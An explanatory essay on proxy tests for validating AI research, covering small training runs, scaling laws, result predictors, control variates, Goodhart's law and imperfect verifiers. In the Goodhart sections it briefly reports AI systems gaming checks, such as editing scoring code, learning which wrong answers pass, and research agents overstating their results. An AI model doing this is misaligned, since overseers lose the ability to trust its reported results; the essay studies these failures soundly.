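A tool that predicts the results of large experiments is a proxy test, meaning a test that replaces the real one and uses fewer resources. Laboratories already rely on several kinds. To get past the validation bottleneck, proxy tests must use far fewer resources than the experiments they replace and have high fidelity, meaning that their results closely track those of the real test.

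### Small training runs

The most common proxy test in AI research is to try a change on a small model first. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the amount of training data. Researchers usually increase the two together, so a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one training run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 runs at 34 million.

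Researchers can also use a scaling law to estimate how a method will perform at sizes they haven't tried. They train models of several sizes, measure each one's loss (its error in predicting text), and fit a curve that falls towards a floor. Suppose the loss is 3 for the smallest model, 2.5 with 100 times the compute and 2.25 with 10,000 times. These numbers fit a curve with a floor of 2, where each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and the floor, so the next one should bring the loss to 2.125. A new training method that produces a lower curve should also be better at full size, provided the curve keeps its shape.

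Lourie and colleagues tested how small the models can be by fitting curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and comparing the predictions with models of up to 268 million. Success depended mainly on how carefully they chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, the results formed no recognisable curve. With 64 combinations a rough curve appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more care because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

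The predictions stayed accurate for about one order of magnitude beyond the fitted models. Further out, small errors grew, and curves fitted to different samples of runs gave widely different estimates of the floor.

Lourie and colleagues applied their method to a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: where to place the layers that keep internal signals in a steady range in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Their small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model, favoured the placement that is now standard. When they extrapolated the two curves with separate floors, the other placement eventually seemed to win, but when they assumed a shared floor, it didn't. They preferred the standard placement partly because it was easier to tune. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so this is weaker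 evidence than settling an open question would be.

Small runs can also help compare training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. The dataset that did better in a pair at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, and the smaller runs used about 2% of the compute. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better with the same compute. That accuracy is good enough to discard weak candidates but not to make a long series of decisions unchecked. A laboratory that made ten independent choices this way would get all ten right only about 11% of the time, although many of its mistakes would probably involve datasets of similar quality.

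Researchers can sometimes redesign a small test so that it better predicts large-scale results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They then trained the small models with a far lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the small models' results and those of carefully tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The new test used no more compute than the old one, but the researchers needed the tuned larger models to find out that it worked.

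### A ranking that changed with size

Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters at each step of training, are an example of what can go wrong. Most laboratories have long used one called AdamW, and researchers who developed alternatives have claimed that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the training data from the amount usually considered efficient for a model's size to eight times as much. On the smaller models they tuned each optimiser separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped.

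Much of the speedup claimed over AdamW disappeared when AdamW was tuned well. In one widely used recipe, a better learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast, so some rival optimizers had only beaten a badly tuned version of it. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon, one of the best at small sizes, also lost its lead over two other optimizers when the amount of data rose to eight times the usual level.

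A laboratory that tested only the smallest models would therefore have expected a gain of up to 40% and got about 10%. At still larger sizes it might have gained nothing, since the curves that Wen and colleagues fitted predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is an extrapolation, because they did not train a model of that size. They also note that the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. That choice wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to treat the predicted reversal as established.

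Testing at several sizes did reveal the shrinking advantage, and it took much less compute than a full-scale run. Small runs are most misleading when researchers use only one size or compare a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

The choice of measure can mislead too. In *ArchSpace* (2026), the final loss of every billion-parameter training run was within 1% of the lowest. The run with the lowest loss didn't score best on practical tasks, so even a perfect prediction of loss would not have identified the best-scoring model.

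### Predicting results without running the experiment

A language model can also estimate the effect of a proposed change from a description of it, without training anything. If the laboratory can trust these estimates, it can evaluate each candidate with very little compute.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested a predictor of experimental results on 2,653 real experiments, totaling 171,862 hours of H100 chip time. The experiments covered initial training, later refinement and the speed of finished models. The predictor's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real rankings when it received only a description, and 0.77 when it also received records of earlier experiments on the same system. When the predictor chose 3 of every 16 candidates to run, adding the records cut the average gap between its best choice and the best available candidate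 by 58%.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same project. Some error is unavoidable because the same experiment can give different results, so the paper estimates this minimum error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Current models have closed about half the gap between the minimum and the error from guessing that the next score will equal the last. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around 2030.

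Predicting which of two quite different ideas will work is harder. In one test, the system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) chose correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is still useful for deciding what to try first.

In the natural sciences, predictions are much less reliable. *SciPredict* (2026) found that leading models predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental results correctly, while human experts managed about 20%. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable without an experiment, and only 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models could not tell which of their predictions were reliable. This limits how many experiments they can replace, because a laboratory can safely skip an experiment only if it knows that particular prediction is reliable.

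### Simulators, automatic scores and proofs

A simulated environment stands in for the setting where a system will eventually work. To test an agent that answers customers, for example, a laboratory could have other AI models play the customers and run thousands of conversations overnight, without making real customers wait or suffer from a mistake. But if the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, the laboratory may choose an agent that annoys people.

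Scientific simulators have similar errors. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) warns that simulations introduce their own biases, and that AI systems are better at filling gaps within their training data than at going beyond it. Collecting real data to correct these errors can be slow, since a single experiment to determine a protein's structure may take months. In a later essay, *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, he points out that AI became good at short-term weather forecasting only after more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining them with sensor data.

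Automatic scoring takes even less effort when a program can measure everything that matters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs this way. A person gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. Google's Gemini language models write variations on the starting program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each one. Only correct programs with high scores go back into a pool, where they become the basis for further variations, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes.

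AlphaEvolve's uses include scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits in AI chips and making the training of language models more efficient, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). AlphaEvolve depends on language models, so faster training can help to produce the models that write its next candidates. This loop works without a human sorting the candidates one by one, although it should struggle if the bottleneck argument is right.

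AlphaEvolve works because a computer can verify its candidates, but there is no quick way to check whether a new architecture will produce a more useful model. Even automatic checks need computing power. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's total evaluation time rises in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. If scoring takes one minute, 10,000 candidates take about a week on one processor, or 50 minutes on 200. If every candidate needs a three-day training run, the same search takes about 82 years of chip time.

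People also have to write the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians and other experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They still had to use their judgement, but on the scoring rules instead of on thousands of candidates. A faulty rule may let candidates score well without solving the problem.

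Formal proof avoids this risk for a limited set of questions. A person or an AI system writes an argument in a precise language, and a small, trusted program checks that every step follows from the rules. Duraisamy notes that a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, but finding the proof may take far longer. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but needed much more time than the human contestants had. A proof can show that a faster program always gives the same answer as the old one, but not that a training method will make a model better at research.

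### When a proxy test pays for itself

A predictor or simulator saves resources overall when

real tests it replaces > real tests to validate it + real tests to revalidate it as research moves on

If the tests differ in size, a laboratory should add up the compute they use instead of counting them. It should also subtract the compute used to run the proxy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a predictor whose results illustrate this rule. For one model with 100 million parameters, they gave the predictor 320 experimental records and checked its predictions against 160 others. Each of the 480 experiments took about 18 hours of chip time. A laboratory could then run only the 3 most promising candidates in every batch of 16, saving 13 tests per batch. The tests saved would make up for the initial 480 after 37 batches, or 592 candidates.

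The laboratory would occasionally miss the best candidate, but on average it would lose only about 5% as much gain as it would by choosing three at random. However, the same predictor without any records had already reduced this figure to about 21%. A laboratory satisfied with that could have skipped most of the 480 tests and run only those needed to check that the predictor worked.

Suppose the laboratory moves to a new generation of models after every 20 batches, so the predictor saves 260 tests per generation. This number and the numbers of tests needed for revalidation in the table are invented. In the first generation, the laboratory uses 480 tests to save 260, so it ends up 220 tests behind.

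| Tests to revalidate for each new generation | Net saving in each later generation | When the predictor has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 210 | Third generation |
| 200 | 60 | Fifth generation |
| 300 | −40 | Never |

In the long run, revalidation therefore matters more than the initial cost.

The first row may be realistic when the next system resembles the last. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested a predictor that had records from four other training set-ups but none from the one being tested. Its average rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.63 when it had no records at all, so some of the knowledge carried over. But all five set-ups used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, so the results don't establish that the same records would help with a model a thousand times larger.

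The predictor would pay for itself sooner if the laboratory could check it on experiments it was running anyway.

### Combining cheap tests with real ones

A laboratory can combine proxy tests with real ones through a statistical method called control variates, which uses many proxy results to correct for chance error in a small number of real ones.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much a new method helps on average across 1,000 tasks. It runs the expensive test on ten tasks chosen at random and finds an average gain of 2%. A cheap test gives a gain of 3% on the same ten tasks but only 2.4% on all 1,000. The ten tasks were apparently unusually favourable. The laboratory can correct for this with

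corrected average = real average + b × (cheap average on all tasks − cheap average on the ten)

where b is the change in the real result that typically accompanies a one-point change in the cheap one. If b is 0.5, the corrected gain is 2 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 3) = 1.7%.

The size of the saving depends on the correlation between the two tests, r. With the best value of b and unlimited cheap tests, the correction removes a share r² of the random variation in the estimate. The number of real tests needed for a given precision therefore falls by a factor of

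1 ÷ (1 − r²)

An estimate that would normally take 500 real tests takes 95 if r, the correlation between real results and those from simulated or small-scale tests, is 0.9, and 10 if r is 0.99. The saving is smaller when the number of simulated or small-scale tests is limited, because their average is uncertain too.

| Correlation r | Reduction in real tests, unlimited cheap tests | Reduction with ten cheap tests per real one |
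|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 0.9 | 5.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 0.95 | 10-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 0.99 | 50-fold | 8.5-fold |

The simulation or small-scale test doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms, because a constant error, such as overstating every gain by two percentage points, cancels out in the formula. But the laboratory must choose the tasks for its real tests at random from the same set that the simulations or small-scale tests cover, and it needs enough real results to estimate b. If the new method is different enough to change the relationship between the two kinds of test, a correction based on the old b can make the estimate less precise.

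The method is also limited to improving estimates of an average over many tasks. These estimates help a laboratory decide whether a technique works in general, but they don't show how a single full-scale training run will turn out, because there is no large set of such runs to average over.

Most of the benefit comes at very high correlations, which are hard to reach and to confirm. To go from 0.9 to 0.99, a laboratory has to cut the share of variation that the cheap test misses from 19% to 2%, and it can only find out what the test misses by comparing its results with real ones. Suppose a laboratory has run both the cheap test and the real one on 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.9. Under standard statistical assumptions, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.95, so the saving could be between 2.8-fold and about 10-fold.

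Some evidence suggests that more thinking is a poor substitute for this data. On the 100-million-parameter model, Wang, Liu and colleagues raised the rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65 by having the predictor reason for much longer. Giving it experimental records raised the correlation to 0.89 even with little reasoning. If these were ordinary correlations, they would reduce the number of real tests needed 1.6-fold, 1.7-fold and 4.9-fold respectively, but the formula doesn't strictly apply to rank correlations, so these factors are only illustrative. The comparison still supports the view that validation is a bottleneck, because longer reasoning without data helped little. On the other hand, the low learning rate that made small training runs so much more informative was a change in the design of the test, and a laboratory can reuse an idea like that with no extra effort.

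### Protein structures and drug trials

The best-known case of prediction replacing experiments comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and determining one shape in a laboratory could once take an entire doctorate. DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on known structures, predicts a shape from the amino acid sequence in seconds.

Duraisamy estimates that the data behind AlphaFold probably took 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that AlphaFold did the equivalent of a billion years of such work in one year, which would be 10,000 times what went into the data. That ratio overstates the gain, because nobody would have spent a doctorate on each protein structure it predicted. Even so, AlphaFold almost certainly passed the break-even point, partly because biologists had already collected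 the data over decades for their own research.

But AlphaFold replaced only one kind of experiment. It predicts a static structure, while a drug developer also needs to know what a molecule will do in a living body. Chemists still have to make the molecule, and researchers have to test it in animals and then in people, which takes years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, say AlphaFold helps greatly in designing candidates, but that experiments and clinical trials may limit overall productivity for a long time.

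AI research gets most of its feedback faster than biology does. But its nearest equivalents to a clinical trial are full-scale training runs and real-world use, and these have the least certain proxies.

### Improvements unlike earlier ones

A proxy test is least reliable for changes that differ from those its developers used to build and check it. In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' examples, a simple statistical predictor forecast that a variant of Muon would improve Nanochat, a small model, because similar changes had helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model given a description of Nanochat, but no experimental records, predicted the drop in performance almost exactly. General knowledge can therefore prevent some of these mistakes.

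A more serious mistake affected the whole field. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from relatively small training runs that, as compute budgets grow, developers should increase model size much faster than training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should increase at the same rate. In the meantime, according to Lourie and colleagues, developers had trained large models on too little data. Later work traced much of the disagreement to choices, such as which parameters to count, that particularly distort results from small models.

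*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that correcting this mistake made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023, assuming that developers had followed the two recipes. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its tests of improvements on small models, together with estimates from other research, account for less than a hundredfold gain.

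Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as models grow. The largest was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. This change and a better balance between model size and data account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A small test would have shown that the transformer was better but greatly understated its advantage. However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their estimate for large models depends on the kind of long extrapolation that Lourie and colleagues warn about.

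Optimists about proxies can reply that an improvement doesn't have to be radical to count. In TasteVal, AI models design experiments on research problems and a separate AI agent carries them out. The best model matched the results of the best human experts with 2.3 times less computing time, although the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. None of these, and none of the human experts' solutions, contained a major component that was new to the research literature. Most of the more efficient ones combined known methods, and a proxy built on past experiments should work best on such combinations.

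Seventy improvements of 1% each would double efficiency if their effects multiplied, but in practice the effects may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues combined a group of improvements whose separate effects should have multiplied to 21.7-fold, and found a gain of only 7.9-fold. That is still a large gain, but it shows that a laboratory can't predict the improvement in its final model by multiplying the gains from separate small tests.

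The TasteVal result also comes from tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made quick and reliable to score. They warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas instead of better combinations of old ones. A laboratory would then need more full-scale experiments for each improvement, because its records would contain few similar cases to base predictions on.

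## What happens when the checks are imperfect

A quick test that is often wrong still lets a laboratory screen thousands of ideas it could never test in full. Whether the quantity makes up for the errors depends partly on how many ideas are screened and how often the test is wrong, and partly on how accurate the test remains once everyone is trying to score well on it.

### Picking the best of many

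Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate improvements whose true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average candidate does nothing for training efficiency, and the standard deviation (the typical spread) is 1%. The laboratory gives each candidate a cheap test and adopts the one with the highest score. On average

true gain = r × M × spread of true values

where r is the correlation between score and true value, and M is how many standard deviations the highest of N random draws lies above the average. M is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. With a perfect test, the laboratory gains about 2.5%. If r is 0.5, it gains about 1.25%.

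The laboratory's own records will look much better than that. If each score is the true value plus a random error, an r of 0.5 means scores vary twice as much as true values do, so the winning score shows a gain of about 5%. The winner is usually a candidate that was both good and lucky, and its score includes the luck. The score overstates the gain by a factor of 1 ÷ r², which is four here. After 20 such rounds, the records would show a 2.7-fold improvement when the real one was 1.3-fold. A laboratory that knows r can correct its records, but it will still have picked worse candidates than a better test would have found.

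| Candidates | M | True gain if r = 0.4 | True gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 increases the gain by 29%, while doubling the correlation doubles the gain. A laboratory with an r of 0.4 would have to test more than two million candidates, instead of 100, to double its gain through quantity alone. This favours the bottleneck argument, because it means that producing more ideas is a poor substitute for better validation. But the formula assumes that the extra candidates are no better than the first ones, which may not be true if a better model proposes them.

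The result changes if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Suppose that each time a large value doubles, the chance that an idea exceeds it falls only fourfold. The best of 1,000 ideas is then worth about 3.2 times as much as the best of 100, instead of 1.29 times. If the test's errors are modest, an idea that valuable stands out even on a fairly poor test, so searching widely makes sense.

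If the screening test occasionally makes enormous errors, the highest score is probably one of them. Even a test with no enormous errors can produce too many false alarms when good ideas are rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a real breakthrough, and the screening test passes every breakthrough and 1% of everything else. It then passes about ten duds for each breakthrough, so the laboratory must run about 11 full-scale tests per breakthrough. Screening ten times as many candidates doesn't change that ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces it to about two.

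Something like this may have happened in drug development. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model of drug selection to explain the contrast. Over much of the model's range, raising a test's correlation with results in patients by 0.1 improved decisions more than screening ten times as many molecules did. When the correlation was very low, even screening a thousand times as many molecules barely helped.

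One hypothesis for the decline in drug discovery productivity is that companies used up their best tests. A laboratory model that predicts well for a disease soon yields good drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases without such a model. The decline surely has other causes too, but this is a discouraging precedent for AI research, where the remaining problems may also be the ones with the worst tests.

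Scannell and Bosley also found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the final result. A laboratory that asks several similar AI models to judge the same proposals could have this problem.

### When the score becomes the target

The calculation above treats r as fixed, but in practice r tends to fall once a laboratory starts optimising for the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

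*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier. First, picking the highest score favours candidates that scored well by luck, which the best-of-N arithmetic already includes. Second, hard optimisation reaches candidates unlike any on which the score was reliable. Third, the score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure, as when a laboratory notices that its better models write longer answers and starts training for length. Fourth, the system under test may exploit flaws in the test, for example by editing the scoring code.

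Selection alone weakens the correlation between test scores and true value, even if nobody cheats. If that correlation is 0.8 across all candidates, it is only about 0.38 among the top-scoring 1%, because these candidates have similar scores and the test's errors are as large as ever. A laboratory that builds its next round from the winners will therefore find it harder to choose between candidates with the same test.

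The harm from further optimisation depends on how large the rare, extreme errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the correlation among the top candidates fades very slowly if the errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than that, the correlation can turn negative, and then choosing higher scores makes the true result worse. With errors of this kind, the paper advises against selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates even when r is 0.99. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this work to errors that depend on the true value. They found that this dependence doesn't change the basic picture when both the errors and the true values have few extremes. Nobody knows which kind of error is typical of tests in AI research, but scoring bugs do sometimes give full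 marks to nonsense, which is an extreme error.

Reusing the same test questions creates another false gain. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will score about 83%, and with 1,000 versions the best will score about 84%, although no version is better than the others. An AI agent can make this worse by using each score to decide what to try next. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that this could in principle create a large gap between test scores and performance on new data, and investigates why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research.

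*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, measured how much a bad check can hold back AI research agents. The agents entered 30 past machine-learning competitions and kept improving their entries for up to 72 hours. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers fixed the validation data at the start, hid the answers and did the scoring separately. The table shows the average percentage of competitors that the agents' entries would have beaten on the real test data.

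| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8% | 76.0% |

With self-scoring, two more days of computing brought no improvement. Earlier researchers had blamed similar failures on overfitting, in which agents tailor their entries to the particular validation examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected inconsistent scoring, caused for example by lucky choices of validation data. Under hidden scoring, it made little difference whether they chose the final entry using the examples the agents had been optimising for or examples kept out of the search. This supported their explanation, but they warn that overfitting could appear with more computing power.

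The repair required only a separate scoring system and a fifth of the training data, and nobody had to judge the entries by hand. So this stall came from a badly designed check, not a basic shortage of validation. However, most research lacks the agreed-upon score that a competition has.

### A closed laboratory and the world outside

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, thinks that automated AI research would run into Goodhart's law on a much larger scale. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at its own tests. His argument runs as follows:

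1. AI systems get good at what they can practise.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have the data that practice requires.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't supply them, because the AI system can't tell whether it has succeeded at a task it doesn't yet understand.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow.

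The second step is stronger than the amount of text on the internet suggests, because most of that text describes work without recording how people did it. A language model can write good strategy advice for a board game and still play badly. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the big exception, because the code online is the work itself.

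He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software, to show that scores can diverge from usefulness. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic grading accepted. That is a serious error rate, given that software fixes are among the easier things to check. But models could still be improving steadily, since a model that produces more acceptable fixes would probably score higher too.

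Reed also argues that some information doesn't exist yet, though he calls this argument speculative. Nobody can look up how customers will react to a new product, because the customers themselves don't know until they see it. A simulator inside a data centre would have to invent their reactions. The argument seems right for products and negotiations, but it matters much less for questions such as whether a new training method uses fewer chips.

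The people who build practice tasks for AI companies also complain of scarcity. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, one such company, says the work depends heavily on human experts. For instance, to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them. He says that anyone who tries to scale up too fast will "just produce slop."

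Reed thinks the same shortage would slow AI research, which includes running huge clusters of computers and making the chips for them. Even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he would expect collecting enough data to take months and the first attempt to train on it to fail. Developers of self-driving cars have already needed decades, because a car can't crash a million times to learn to drive, whereas AlphaZero could learn chess in four hours by playing against itself.

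### Three replies

The shortage matters less where checking is easier than producing. For example, a computer can instantly check the two prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, even when finding them is practically impossible. In mathematics and programming, AI companies already have systems attempt huge numbers of problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train their successors on them. This approach helps much less with a business strategy or a long research programme, where judging a proposal takes much of the same knowledge as making it.

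Tom Davidson, whose estimates of compute limits appear earlier, replies that the ability to learn could transfer between fields even when the skills don't. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so learning from little data is possible. If an AI system could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery from digital material, it would probably have found a good general method of learning. It might then need only a small sample of real tasks to confirm that the method works elsewhere. He also expects money to help, as AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

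Reed answers that researchers in a closed laboratory couldn't tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. This looks more like a practical obstacle than a fundamental one. A laboratory could keep whole fields out of training and test on them, and it would need far less data to compare two methods than to teach a model every job. But it can only hold out fields for which it already has data, and the physical world may differ from all of them.

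The third reply is that a check doesn't have to be very good if a loop can use it many times. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied models that learn by trial and error from a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. In their mathematical model, the outcome depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

If J is positive, the model steadily improves, and a low J only slows the improvement. If J is zero, the model learns nothing. If J is negative, it gets worse until wrong answers take over. Experiments that trained a small model to write code, with artificial errors added to the checks, showed the same change from improvement to decline at J = 0.

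A weak check can be enough if it is repeated and its mistakes are independent each time. Suppose half of a large set of answers are correct, and a checker passes 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.3. After one round of filtering, 64% of the remaining answers are correct. If the checker's mistakes are independent in each round, the share rises to 84% after three rounds and 94% after five. If it always makes the same mistakes, the share stays at 64% however often the laboratory repeats the check.

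Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance for random errors. They trained a model on short programming problems and reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen share of the answer batches. With 20% of batches reversed, the model's final performance was within one percentage point of normal, and with 30% it was about two points lower. At 40% it fell substantially. The results are uncertain enough that the true losses could be larger. The errors were also drawn at random each time, so no particular mistake persisted.

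They also replaced the tests with AI models that predicted whether the code would pass. With the larger of two judges, the trained model reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it learned from the real tests. With the smaller judge, it reached only 0.704. Each result comes from a single training run, and the judges differed in more than one way. Still, a weak judge with systematic errors lowered the score far more than a fairly high rate of random errors did.

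So the checker has to beat chance consistently, including on the new kinds of answers the improved system produces. Goodhart's law applies again here, because a model that learns which wrong answers pass will produce more of them. J can therefore fall during training and may eventually turn negative. Some AI research agents have already overstated their results. To prevent this, a laboratory has to keep measuring J against a check it trusts, but a modest random sample might be enough.

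Training is also limited in Rad and colleagues' model because it can make correct answers more common only if the system already produces one sometimes. A consistent check therefore addresses the worry about noise, but not the question of where entirely new abilities would come from.

### Acceleration where checks are cheap

Both sides could be right about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which contributes to better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Only narrow capability has to improve for the research loop to speed up. An AI system could keep getting better at making AI more efficient without getting much better at running a hospital.

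The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is still that the total elasticity of the research loop exceeds 1. For broad capability, a further term matters:

total elasticity of the research loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is how strongly better algorithms raise broad capability, and the added term is the percentage by which it changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, so the research loop accelerates, but pass-through falls by 0.2% for every 1% rise in efficiency, making the sum 0.9. Each tenfold rise in efficiency then increases the growth rate of efficiency by 26% but reduces the growth rate of broad capability by 21%.

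Pass-through could fall if ordinary training can make AI superhuman at improving algorithms while other practical work needs data that nobody has. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they call the clean split between the two a strong simplification. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so they would probably speed up along with AI research.

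If a loop reached escape velocity only in these areas, progress would be very uneven. Training a model of a given ability would need less and less compute, software would improve quickly, and long-standing mathematical problems might be solved in quick succession. Materials science could benefit where calculations are reliable. Progress in management or medicine would still depend on how fast people could try things and see what happened. Even optimists accept that some experiments can't be hurried, because a trial of whether a drug slows ageing may have to wait for people to age.

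The narrow gains in this scenario would be real. A proof that passes a formal checker is valid, and a training run that needs half the chips leaves the other half free. In a pure Goodhart Singularity, scores would rise without even these benefits. A laboratory could tell the two apart by retraining its models with the new methods and measuring the compute saved, then testing the models on outside work that it had never used to choose between candidates.

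Current evidence fits the uneven picture but doesn't establish it. AI has increased the amount of code developers write far more than the number of software releases, and models do much better on benchmarks than on OpenAI's internal research tasks. Both gaps could instead be ordinary delays that shrink as people learn to use the tools. Neither is evidence that the narrow loop has reached escape velocity.

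The boundary may also move. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. Broad capability could then catch up quickly, because each hour of real-world use would teach a model much more than it does today. Cheaper algorithms would also free compute for simulations in other fields. It would still take time for a patient to recover or a customer to decide, but a model that learned more from each outcome would need fewer of them.

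## What tests of AI research show so far

If AI speeds up research mainly where results are easy to check, the effect should appear first in projects that a program can score. AI agents now run whole projects of that kind and do well, but they do much worse when experts have to judge the results. The gap could mean that validation is holding AI research back, or that current models lack a skill that later models may have.

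### Research that a program can score

Anthropic repeats the training-program exercise described earlier each time it releases a model. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, but doesn't say how far the researcher would get with more time. A 52-fold speedup also requires a very inefficient starting program, so a laboratory that has tuned its code for years probably can't expect a similar gain.

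Agents have also beaten people in a public contest. The goal was to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimiser and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on this for two weeks. They got through about 10,000 training runs because each took only about 1.4 hours of chip time on average. The best run needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

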